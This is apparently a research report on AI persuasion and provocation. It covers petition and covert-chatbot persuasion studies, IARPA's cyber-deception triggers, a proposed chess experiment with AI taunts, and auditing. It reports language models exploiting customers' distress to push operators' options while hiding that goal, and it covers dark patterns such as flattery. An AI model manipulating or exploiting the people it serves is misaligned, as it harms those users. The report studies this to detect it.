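Facts matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, using one of eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

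One of the eight strategies used vivid images and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage. People who received it reported stronger emotions, which suggests that an AI model can arouse emotions on request. It produced more signatures than presenting facts did, but fewer than helping people plan when and how to sign or leading them through a series of small commitments. The differences between the strategies were small. Outrage seems to have motivated people, much as insults made Yip and colleagues' students try harder.

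Most of these experiments paid people to discuss the topic. Under such conditions, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The effects also fade. In the comparison with debaters, the AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

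Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had changed opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers point out that a chatbot cannot make people have an openly persuasive conversation.

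This limit may matter less for provocation. A person who never mentions economic policy gives a chatbot no opening to argue about it. But a chess player in the middle of a game will probably read a message about her last move, and she can't easily leave without losing. The eight-week experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects from covert political argument, but rather weak evidence about taunts.

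It is also unclear how well a warning would protect someone. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning made people less susceptible to political persuasion by AI. But in the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Both warnings concerned changes of opinion rather than provocation.

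### Questions with right answers

None of these chatbot experiments compared how well people reasoned or performed with and without provocation, so they did not test step 5 of the chain. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the model promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and neither choice was a mistake.

The same studies did include questions with right answers. After the conversation, participants answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk. They also took a quiz on how much they would receive if they kept their extra bonus safe, or if they invested it and its value stayed the same or rose. The studies used these questions to collect background information and check that people understood the task. Comparing scores across the three randomly assigned groups would have been a rough test of impairment.

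The payout quiz would probably be the more sensitive test, because people had to work out the answers, whereas many know from memory that inflation can erode savings. If the people who had talked to the manipulative model got more of those sums wrong, that would suggest the conversation had impaired them. The researchers would still need to know whether those people were frightened or just tired of reading.

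Even that test might miss a real effect, because researchers cannot ethically frighten people as badly as a fraudster would. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low for this reason, offering bonuses of only a few dollars. A fraud victim who believes he will lose his life savings by noon has much more to distract him from doing the sums.

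## Cyber defences designed to make attackers perform worse

People who defend computer networks say openly that they want intruders to fail. In 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a 45-month programme called ReSCIND to make hackers less effective by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The programme's aims are public, so the harm to performance is clearly deliberate and meant to benefit defenders. It is less clear how well the methods work and whether emotion plays any part.

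IARPA's *ReSCIND* web page lists five main contractors (Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon and SRI) and three research organisations that test their work. The contractors build "sensors", which estimate from ordinary network data whether an attacker has a particular weakness, and "triggers", which activate the weakness or make it worse. Sensors perform step 2 in the chain. Triggers resemble the provocation in step 3, but they count as provocation only if their designers intend them to upset the attacker, and most are designed to mislead. IARPA also wants algorithms that adapt these defences automatically.

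IARPA counts common decision-making biases and the limits of human thinking as weaknesses. SRI's *ASCEND* project also counts culture, personality traits and emotional states. According to SRI, a trigger can strengthen a bias directly or amplify an emotional state that encourages the bias. Amplifying an emotional state would be provocation in the full sense. SRI studied 327 people from 59 countries in hacking contests. At conferences in Argentina and Italy, 58 of them wore sensors that recorded brain activity, heart activity and sweating. SRI lists the effect of triggers on emotional states among its analyses but gives no results.

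### Triggers in a simulated business

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report testing such triggers on 61 people who had passed a hacking skills test. Each person had 16 hours over two days to break into a simulated small business and steal valuable data. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed a complete route to the best-protected data. Two groups, of 19 and 22 people, attacked the network with triggers in place, and a control group of 20 attacked the same network without them.

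One trigger targeted loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. It was a text file, apparently left by an earlier intruder, that mentioned two ways forward. One used login details and was quick but risky, while the other was slower but more likely to work. The researchers expected the slower method to feel like a loss of time. Of the 17 people who came across this trigger, 12 interacted with it.

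Another trigger was designed to exploit base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too much weight to a striking clue and too little to how common something is. The researchers created many accounts with names ending in "-adm" and put them in a group that normally has administrator rights, but removed those rights elsewhere in the system. A careful attacker would check what the accounts could do before trying to use them. Other triggers included a password-protected decoy, meant to keep people working on it because of the effort they had already spent.

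Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, but the control group got further than the groups with triggers (p = .0495). In the control group, 67.8% of commands went to machines on the route to the data, compared with 49.5% in the second trigger group, a large difference (d is about 0.9). Individual results varied about twice as much with triggers, which suggests that the triggers sidetracked some people far more than others. The trigger group also set off more alarms on one machine (p = .038), so the defender would have had a better chance of catching them.

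These results are encouraging for defenders, but they don't show that the biases caused them. The groups took part months apart, so they may have differed in other ways. The control network also had nothing in place of the triggers, and people may have wasted commands because the other network had more to investigate. Even an attacker with no biases would probably look at a file that mentions login details. A fairer control network would have as many extra files and accounts, but none designed to exploit a bias.

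Tests of individual triggers were less successful. The fake administrator accounts did not significantly change how often people used such accounts or how long they took to try to gain higher privileges. Another trigger closed the attacker's session when they ran a particular command, but people who encountered it did not log in noticeably more often.

GAMBiT's original plan included overwhelming attackers' rational thinking with emotion and stress. Beltz and colleagues describe one participant who interacted with more triggers towards the end of the 16 hours, and suggest that frustration, fatigue and time pressure may have built up. But they note that the participant may simply not have come across those triggers earlier, and say the emotional approach needs more research.

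### Five studies by Charles River Analytics

Charles River Analytics ran five studies with expert attackers, each based on a different bias. The results come from the company's own account, *CIRCE*, which gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. According to the company's *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense*, it received $6.1 million for the work and hopes to expand it, so its claims of success need independent support.

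The company reports the best results from the studies of loss aversion and the representativeness heuristic. In the loss-aversion study, the defence threatened what attackers had already gained, and they worked to protect those gains instead of advancing. The representativeness heuristic means judging something by how closely it resembles a typical example. Attackers tend to see outdated machines as easy targets, so the researchers made some machines look outdated to draw attackers away from valuable ones.

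The weakest results came from asymmetric dominance, where adding a poor third option makes one of the other two look better. Cinemas do this by pricing a medium popcorn just below a large one. Decoy targets based on this principle had little overall effect on which machines attackers chose, though they influenced some individual decisions.

*Mental Firewall Breached* (Pharmer, Martey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with 196 psychology students who pretended to rob a bank's computers. Adding a third, more obviously vulnerable system reduced the share who attacked the most secure one only from 45% to 41%.

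The same students also took part in a test of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. In each of ten rounds, they looked through up to ten bank accounts and chose which to steal from. Among students with no other anchor in their instructions, those whose first account was very rich stole from accounts worth an average of $147,265 in the first round, compared with $113,270 for those whose first account was ordinary. By the second round, the effect had disappeared. Real attackers often have days or weeks to recover from a misleading first impression, so a defence that relies on one may not work for long.

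Charles River bases its approach on "oppositional human factors", which reverses the field's usual goal of making systems easier to use. The company says it aims to frustrate attackers until they give up. But the results it describes are about which targets attackers chose and what they protected, not how frustrated they were.

### Professional testers and decoys

An earlier experiment led by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who later managed ReSCIND, provides more evidence on frustration. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) recruited more than 130 red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weak points. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) then analysed a day of attacks by 123 of them.

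Every tester attacked a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half the testers, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked real in scans but could not be broken into. Some testers in each half also read a warning that "there may be deception on the network."

Testers with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks. The average was 4.8 with only the warning, 2.3 with only decoys and 1.9 with both. The decoys made a significant difference, but the warning by itself had no significant effect on any measure.

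When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that named a machine named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so testers choosing at random would have produced about the same result. A network full of decoys is harder to attack even for someone who is thinking clearly, so the decoys' effect on performance doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse.

The warning is better evidence about psychology, because testers with decoys faced the same network whether or not they had been warned. Warned testers specifically targeted about twice as many decoys (3.4 compared with 1.7) and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers went looking for the deception. One tester who identified some of the decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and said the warning "really screwed with my head".

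Testers rated their confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration from 1 to 5 at the end of the day. Confusion was significantly higher among those who had faced decoys and among those who had read the warning. The warning also increased surprise. The 2021 paper's list of significant effects does not include frustration or self-doubt, although some testers wrote that they had been very frustrated.

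In the original paper, frustration and self-doubt were correlated among testers who had read the warning, at 0.39 for those with decoys and 0.58 for those without. These correlations don't link either feeling to performance, and the researchers left it to later work to determine whether confused and frustrated testers did worse.

The testers with both decoys and a warning made the least progress, but only 24% of their end-of-day reports were mainly about failure, compared with 27% in the group with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning gave the testers an excuse, so they felt less responsible. People may play down their failures in a professional report, but the testers seem to have performed much worse without feeling much more like failures, which makes distress a less likely explanation.

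### Bias, uncertainty or emotion?

Decoys and warnings make attackers uncertain about what is real. *The Moonraker Study* (2020) created the same uncertainty by having computers return false results when people typed certain commands. This prevented people from completing a data theft and made them more confused and surprised.

| What the researchers targeted | Study | Effect on attackers | Evidence about emotion |
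|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | Beltz and colleagues | Less progress, more wasted commands and more alarms | No test of its role |
| Biases | Charles River Analytics | Attackers steered to worse targets or slowed down, by unstated amounts | None reported |
| Biases | Pharmer and colleagues | Small or short-lived changes in choices | None reported |
| Uncertainty | Ferguson-Walter and colleagues | Fewer successful attacks with decoys | More confusion and surprise, but no clear rise in frustration |
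| Uncertainty | *The Moonraker Study* | Data theft prevented | More confusion and surprise |
| Emotional states | SRI | No results given | No results given |

None of these studies shows that emotion made attackers perform worse, although researchers are interested in this effect. *Oppositional human factors in cybersecurity* (Ferguson-Walter, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2021) describes deception as a way to directly harm attackers' cognitive and emotional state, and analyses testers' written answers to find out what upset them.

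There is some evidence that deception changes how attackers feel (step 4 of the chain). *Physiological Response to Cyber and Psychological Deception* (2024) reports that stress, measured by heart rate and skin conductance, was related to the use of decoys and warnings.

But failure can cause negative emotions as well as result from them. Gutzwiller, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) found that a lack of progress contributed to four of the five states named in their paper's title, *Frustration, Confusion, Surprise, Confidence, And Self-Doubt*. If a tester spends an hour attacking a decoy, the wasted hour could explain both her frustration and her poor results, even if the frustration didn't affect her performance.

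When attackers rate their frustration at the end of a long day, some of it will come from the work itself rather than the defences. *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, a study of hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, found that operators' fatigue, frustration and cognitive workload all increased significantly over the course of an operation.

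### Inferring an attacker's weaknesses

To tailor triggers to an attacker, defenders would need to know which biases or emotions that person was prone to. Gabrys, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023) report in *Emotional State Classification and Related Behaviors Among Cyber Attackers* that defenders can often infer an attacker's emotional state from data they already collect.

The GAMBiT researchers used a language model, first GPT-4 and then a smaller one, to turn network alarms into a list of the techniques an attacker had tried. Another program used this list to estimate the probability of each of five biases. Its rules are questionable because an attacker who gives up a method after it fails scores higher for base-rate neglect, while one who keeps using a method that has mostly failed scores higher for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs. The researchers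 also scale the five probabilities to add up to 1, so even an attacker with no biases would appear to have at least one.

Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, used GPT-4o to read notes that 17 hackers wrote during an attack and count the ways each hacker tried to keep access to machines they had already broken into. The researchers treated these attempts as a sign of loss aversion. Hackers who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more of these methods, but the correlation between risk-taking and the count (−0.43) was not quite significant (p = .065). Risk-taking became a significant predictor when the researchers adjusted for other factors, though the overall model was not significant.

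The two projects link loss aversion to different behaviour. Hans and colleagues expect loss-averse hackers to make more effort to keep their access. In GAMBiT's model, loss-averse attackers avoid actions that could get them caught, such as setting up a way to keep access. Yet in GAMBiT's trigger for loss aversion, the biased response is taking a risky shortcut. Unless researchers agree on which behaviour shows the bias, they will find it hard to tell whether a trigger has exploited it.

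GAMBiT's triggers also stayed the same throughout an attack, unlike the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a model of human choice. The GAMBiT team hopes to build software that will choose triggers during an attack. So far, the experiments mostly show that people can slow attackers down by filling a network with false leads, not that an AI can work out how to impair a particular person.

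### Intruders and ordinary users

The usual justification for these methods is that the people they impair are trying to do harm. In IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* (2023), Ferguson-Walter argues that wasting attackers' time and effort can delay or stop attacks and expose the attackers sooner. Intruders also have no right to be on the network, and they can avoid its traps by leaving. This argument is strong as long as the traps affect only intruders. Decoy machines affect almost only intruders, because ordinary users have no reason to contact them. A command that unexpectedly closes a session is harder to justify, because an employee might type it too.

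The methods could also work on ordinary users, who have biases too. IARPA notes that online advertising, political campaigns, e-commerce and online games already profit from psychological weaknesses. A shopping site could threaten to take away a customer's accumulated discount, much as Charles River threatened attackers' gains, and could estimate from her clicks whether the threat was likely to work. It could also test its triggers on millions of people instead of 61. The argument about intruders would not justify this, because the customer has done nothing wrong. But most businesses have less reason than a network's defenders to use frustration, because they lose sales when frustrated customers give up, which is what defenders want attackers to do.

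## How to measure the harm in an experiment

An experiment on provocation needs a better control group than Beltz and colleagues' hacking experiment had, because a taunt also takes time to read. Roth and colleagues could not separate the effect of the insult from the effect of the distraction, because their robot talked to everyone. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects.

Suppose researchers recruit regular players on Nora's chess site. Each person plays three ten-minute games against a program whose chat box stays empty. The researchers then assign everyone at random to one of four groups for three more games:

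- **Silence:** the chat box stays empty.
- **Neutral talk:** the program sends bland messages at random moments.
- **Random provocation:** the program sends taunts at random moments.
- **Timed provocation:** the program sends the same taunts, but an affect model chooses the moments.

The program plays at the same strength in every group, close to the person's own level. The person earns £2 for a win, and the program's operator keeps the £2 if the program wins. The operator therefore stands to gain if the person plays worse (step 1 of the chain), and the researchers can count the money it keeps (step 6).

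### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Neutral talk with silence | Any message distracts people |
| Random provocation with neutral talk | Hurtful content does harm beyond the distraction |
| Timed with random provocation | The model's choice of moment adds to the harm |

These comparisons work only if the groups are alike in other ways. The neutral messages should be as long as the taunts and contain the same information. If the taunt is "You missed the fork again, as usual", the neutral version could be "That last move allowed a knight fork". A remark about the weather would be a poor substitute. A player might change her play after the taunt simply because she learned from it that she had blundered.

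The two groups should also receive the same number of messages. An affect model might identify two good moments for a message in one game and seven in another, so the researchers could pair each player in the random group with one in the timed group and send both players the same number.

The effect of timing is the hardest to isolate, because a model that looks for moments when Nora is flustered may often speak while she is working out a long exchange of pieces, when any message would distract her. To test for this, a fifth group could receive neutral messages at the moments the model chose. If those messages did almost as much extra harm as the well-timed taunts, the result would show that the model is good at interrupting people, but not that it is good at upsetting them.

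The model should also run in the silence group and record when it would have spoken. People often play badly just after a blunder, so their moves after a taunt timed to follow one will probably be worse than average even if the taunt has no effect. A fairer comparison is with the moves that players in the silence group make just after the model would have spoken.

### Measuring the emotion

To test step 4, the researchers need to know whether the taunts changed how people felt. They shouldn't rely on the affect model's readings for this, because if the model misclassifies concentration as anger, the experiment would seem to show that taunts make people angry when the taunts only make them concentrate.

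| Measure | What it tracks | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment Manikin | Valence, arousal and dominance | None if people answer at once | Answering interrupts the game |
| State anxiety inventory | Nervousness and worry | A few minutes to complete | May miss anger |
| Heart-rate variability | Nerve signals that slow the heart | At least 10 seconds of recording, ideally 5 minutes | Breathing also changes it |
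| Skin conductance | Arousal | 1 to 5 seconds | Same response to pleasure and distress |
| Cortisol | Hormonal response to stress | Peaks after 35 to 45 minutes | Too slow to link to one message |

The Self-Assessment Manikin has three rows of cartoon figures, one each for valence, arousal and dominance. People pick the figure in each row that best matches how they feel. The dominance row makes it the only measure in the table that could help distinguish anger from fear. Roth and colleagues used it before and after their game, so they could check whether people had arrived in a bad mood. But anger felt on move 19 may have passed by the end of a game. The researchers could stop the clock at a few random points and ask people how they feel then, as long as they did so equally often in all four groups.

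A state anxiety inventory is a longer questionnaire about how nervous or calm a person feels at that moment, so it fits better between games. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave one to 42 pilots, half of whom went through the Trier Social Stress Test. The stressed pilots reported more anxiety and had faster heart rates and more cortisol, which is more convincing than a change in only one of these measures.

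Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure, called RMSSD, takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, 60 and 40, ignoring their signs:

RMSSD = √[(50² + 60² + 40²) / 3] ≈ 51 milliseconds

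A fall in RMSSD suggests that the vagus nerve is slowing the heart less. *Heart Rate Variability and Cardiac Vagal Tone in Psychophysiological Research* (Laborde, Mosley and Thayer, 2017) gives five minutes as the standard recording length, but says that ten seconds can give a valid RMSSD and that averaging several short recordings is better than using one. The researchers could average the RMSSD from the ten seconds after each taunt.

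Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, warn that a change in heart rate variability may reflect breathing instead of emotion. For example, a player who holds her breath while calculating could look upset in the recording. Laborde and colleagues advise against coffee or a meal in the two hours before a recording, and recommend comparing recordings from the same person because individuals differ so much.

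Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and electrodes on two fingers of the hand not holding the mouse can record it. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement* (2024), skin conductance began to rise an average of 2.87 seconds after a video started. If a taunt arrives one second after Nora loses a rook, the two events will probably produce a single rise, so the program should leave several seconds between them.

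*Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* (2013) found that the effect of arousal on skin conductance grew over two minutes, while emotional effects on heart measures tended to fade. Skin conductance may therefore be the better measure for a whole game. But it rises with arousal from pleasant or unpleasant images, so the researchers would still have to ask players whether they were furious or delighted.

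Cortisol is the least useful measure here. *An introductory guide to conducting the Trier Social Stress Test* (Labuschagne, Grace and colleagues, 2019) reports that cortisol typically peaks 35 to 45 minutes after the test starts, by which time a ten-minute chess game would be over. Meals, the time of day and hormonal contraceptives also affect cortisol levels. Even the standard Trier test produces a stress response in only about 80% of adults, according to *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* (2025), and a few taunts would probably affect fewer. Shields and colleagues found that studies with larger rises in cortisol did not show significantly more harm to working memory, so a rise would be a poor indicator of how well someone was playing.

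### Measuring the play

Chess has an unusually good measure of performance. A strong engine can rate a position in hundredths of a pawn, assuming best play from both sides. If a player's best move would leave her 30 ahead and the move she plays leaves her 20 behind, she has lost 50. Her performance is measured by her average loss per move.

A few rules make this measure fairer. The researchers could leave out opening moves that players know by heart and positions where one side is already winning easily. They could also cap the loss from any single move at 300, so that one lost queen doesn't outweigh thirty good moves. They should set these rules before seeing the results, so that they can't choose whichever version makes provocation look most harmful.

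One blunder in a chess game can lead to another, so the researchers could also give everyone the same twenty chess problems, with messages in between, and record errors and response times. They need both measures because a player who makes more mistakes but answers in 8 seconds instead of 12 may only be rushing, whereas one who makes more mistakes in the usual time is thinking less well.

Comparing people with their own earlier games allows for differences in skill, and comparing their change with another group's allows for practice and tiredness. A standardised measure of impairment does both:

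impairment = [(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)] / SD

P1 and P2 are the provoked group's average loss per move in the first three games and the last three. C1 and C2 are the same averages for the comparison group. SD is the standard deviation of players' scores in the first three games. A positive result means harm. Shields and colleagues used a similar formula to compare changes in cortisol.

Suppose the standard deviation is 25 and the experiment gives these results:

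| Group | Loss per move before | Loss per move during | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Neutral talk | 51 | 49 | −2 |
| Random provocation | 49 | 52 | +3 |
| Timed provocation | 50 | 58 | +8 |

Talk of any kind causes an impairment of [−2 − (−4)] / 25 = 0.08. Hurtful content adds [3 − (−2)] / 25 = 0.20, and good timing adds (8 − 3) / 25 = 0.20. Compared with silence, timed provocation causes a total impairment of 0.48. Without the silence group, the researchers would have missed part of this impairment because they wouldn't have known that players left alone improve by 4.

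### How many people the experiment needs

Small groups can differ by chance, so researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% power. This means that if the effect is real and as large as they expect, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.5 requires about 64 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 393. Exact calculations give slightly higher figures than the formula.

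In the invented results, detecting the total impairment of 0.48 would take about 70 people per group. Detecting the separate effects of content and timing, at 0.20 each, would take 393 per group, or almost 1,600 people in all. For the effect of neutral talk, it would take about 2,450 per group. An experiment large enough to show that a program impairs its opponents can therefore be far too small to show how much content, timing and neutral talk each contribute.

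Many studies of stress are much smaller. *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions* (Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 stressed people with 20 rested ones, and Roth and colleagues also had 20 per group. Groups of this size reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. In Shields and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect of stress on working memory was about 0.2 standard deviations, which a study with 20 people per group would detect only about one time in ten. When such a study did detect the effect, it would exaggerate it, because the difference between the groups has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant.

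The task matters as much as the number of people. Shields and colleagues found an effect of 0.30 when people had a lot to hold in mind, but only 0.05 when they didn't, and the smaller effect could easily be chance. They estimate an effect of about 0.52 under the most favourable conditions, which 57 people per group would be enough to detect. For chess, this suggests using positions that require long calculation.

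An experiment on provocation should use a two-sided test, which can detect improvement as well as harm, because stress and insults have both improved performance on some tasks. A one-sided test would need fewer people but can detect only harm.

Testing several comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, which Akbulut and colleagues corrected for in their manipulation studies. With three comparisons, researchers can simply divide the 5% significance level by three, which increases the required sample by about a third. Adjusting for players' scores in the first three games can reduce the required sample. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed.

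Counting wins instead of loss per move would require a much larger experiment. To detect a rise in the program's win rate from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,560 people per group if each played one game. They should still report wins, because the operator collects money only when the program wins.

### Did the emotion cause the fall?

If taunted players become angry and play worse, the anger may have caused the worse play. Researchers often test such explanations with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose taunts raise anger by 1.5 points on a nine-point scale, and each extra point of anger is associated with an additional loss of 2 hundredths of a pawn per move. The analysis would attribute to anger 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 5 hundredths that hurtful content added to the loss.

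The researchers randomly assigned the taunts but not the anger. They can therefore be fairly confident that taunts caused the 1.5-point difference, but the link between anger and bad moves is only a correlation among players. Players could be getting angry because they are losing. Measuring anger before the next move helps with this problem, but not with a third factor that affects both anger and play. Players who slept badly might be quicker to anger and also worse at chess. A player who reads the taunt three times might become angrier and also have less time to think, in which case the researchers would attribute a bad move to anger when distraction caused it.

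A better test is to change the emotion separately from the message. After each taunt or neutral message, the program could stop the clock for a minute while half the players do a calming exercise and the other half read something dull. Suppose that, compared with neutral messages, taunts worsened play by 0.08 pawns per move in the reading group but by only 0.02 in the exercise group. If the exercise also made the taunted players less angry, and didn't improve play much after neutral messages, this would be good evidence that emotion caused most of the harm.

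The dull reading is important because time alone can calm people, as it seems to have done in Gneezy and Imas's grip contest. The researchers would also need to choose the exercise carefully, because slow breathing can change heart-rate variability directly, so a rise in variability would not prove that the player felt calmer. The exercise might also work by taking the player's mind off the taunt, which would make it harder to tell an emotional effect from a lingering distraction. That wouldn't matter much if anxiety does its harm through worry, as the distraction account proposes.

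This test needs a large sample because it compares two uncertain differences. With a standard deviation of 25, the gap between 8 and 2 is an effect size of 0.24, and detecting it would take about 545 people in each of four groups.

Biologists can sometimes block a mechanism more precisely. Shields and colleagues describe an experiment in which blocking certain cortisol receptors eliminated an effect of stress on people's ability to stop a response. Researchers have no comparable way to remove only anger. They could instead produce the same anger without a taunt, by asking people to write about past events as Castagnetti and colleagues did, and test whether it impairs chess to the same degree. If calming people and angering them without a taunt both changed their play as expected, the results would be hard to explain without emotion.

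### Consent, deception and distress

The experiment works best if participants don't know its purpose, but they need to know enough to decide whether to take part. A consent form could state that the program may send messages, some of which may be unpleasant, and that anyone can leave at any time and still be paid, without mentioning that the study is about provocation. Roth and colleagues did something similar. They told people they would play against a robot but explained the true purpose only afterwards.

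Labuschagne and colleagues list conditions under which psychologists consider deception acceptable. The study must be likely to make a valuable contribution, the deception must not be expected to cause severe or lasting distress, and the researchers must explain it as soon as they can. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised Akbulut and colleagues' studies. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, so each session ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on whether people had understood. A chess experiment would need the same care, because a player who never learns that the taunts were scripted might go on believing them. Its researchers should also pay everyone the full bonus, since it would be unfair for people to lose money because of the group they were in.

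There is no exact limit on how much distress researchers may cause. The Trier Social Stress Test is a useful reference point because researchers use it worldwide. It causes moderate stress, and Labuschagne and colleagues allow ten minutes for debriefing afterwards. Taunts about chess moves would probably be milder than the test. Taunts about a player's intelligence or private life might not be, so the program should choose taunts from a list the ethics committee has approved instead of writing its own.

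The timed group needs extra protection. A model that detects when people are most upset may send its worst messages to someone who is already struggling, and this risk grows as the model improves. The researchers could limit the number of taunts and have the program stop if a player reports strong distress. Their analysis would have to include players who stopped early. Otherwise, if the angriest players quit, provocation could look harmless.

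These limits would restrict the experiment to mild provocation. The researchers could learn a little about stronger kinds by comparing the harm done at two levels, such as a dry remark and a sharper one. Shields and colleagues rated stressful procedures on a five-point scale of severity and found that the harm to working memory grew by about 0.13 standard deviations with each point. But insults can also make people try harder, so a much crueller message could do more or less harm than the trend suggests.

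## How to detect it in products, and what the law requires to be shown

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets taunted and measure what happens next. When a product includes a program that taunts people, different people each see only part of the evidence.

| Who | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Conversations that users share or a browser extension collects | The operator's instructions, the training reward, other users' results |
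| Company | Its own instructions and rewards, every message and every move | How users felt, unless it asks them |
| Regulator | Complaints, and whatever it has the power to demand | The results of tests that the company never ran |

In Europe, which authority can demand evidence depends partly on who built the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out how the European Commission's AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. The AI Office generally supervises a product if its maker also developed the general-purpose model it runs on. If Nora's chess site rented its model from another company, a national authority would normally be responsible instead.

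### Screening transcripts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much an auditor can learn from conversations alone. They had 15 language models advise the customers of invented companies. In one example, an airline customer very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no hidden goal. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

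Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the operator's option. When customers said they were anxious, the models mostly suggested that the operator's option would let them stop worrying. This exploits an emotion the customer already has rather than provoking one, although a company could do both by upsetting people first.

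The researchers then trained small language models to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it saw only the reply, and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

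The detectors did worst with vulnerable customers, for whom mistakes matter most. With replies from freely available models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for matched customers who had said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because kind replies also mention the customer's troubles, so they share many words with exploitative ones.

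False alarms are a bigger problem in a real product, where most replies are innocent. Suppose 1 reply in 200 is exploitative, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 400 exploitative ones and 4,975 innocent ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The detector could still help choose which conversations a person should read, but its flags would be poor evidence against a company.

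Telling whether the operator is responsible is harder still, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. When the model was instructed to hide its goal, the detectors' score for telling the two cases apart fell to between 53% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Two people who tried it on 50 such replies got 56% and 66% right. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their score to 84% on models that were not in the training data. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up.

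None of these detectors was trained on taunts, and they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. A taunt may also look harmless. "You missed the same thing on Tuesday" is true and fairly polite, and a good coach might write it. The words don't show whether the program sent the message because it makes Nora play worse.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, so an auditor can test a model without waiting for users to complain. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to elicit six "dark patterns", or designs that steer people against their own intentions. The six are favouring the developer's products, encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend, flattering the user's opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it.

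The researchers tested 14 language models and used three of them to judge the replies. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations on average, with rates ranging from 13% for flattery to 79% for changed meanings. These figures don't show how often the patterns occur in everyday use, because the prompts were designed to provoke them. The judges may also have been biased, since the Gemini judge found less favouritism in replies from Google's Gemini models than the other two judges did.

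None of the six categories covers making a user anxious or angry. The closest is encouraging friendship to keep people using the product, which is nearly the opposite of taunting them. Kran and colleagues based the categories mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they note that other products may have different dark patterns. One such product could be a game whose maker profits from players' mistakes.

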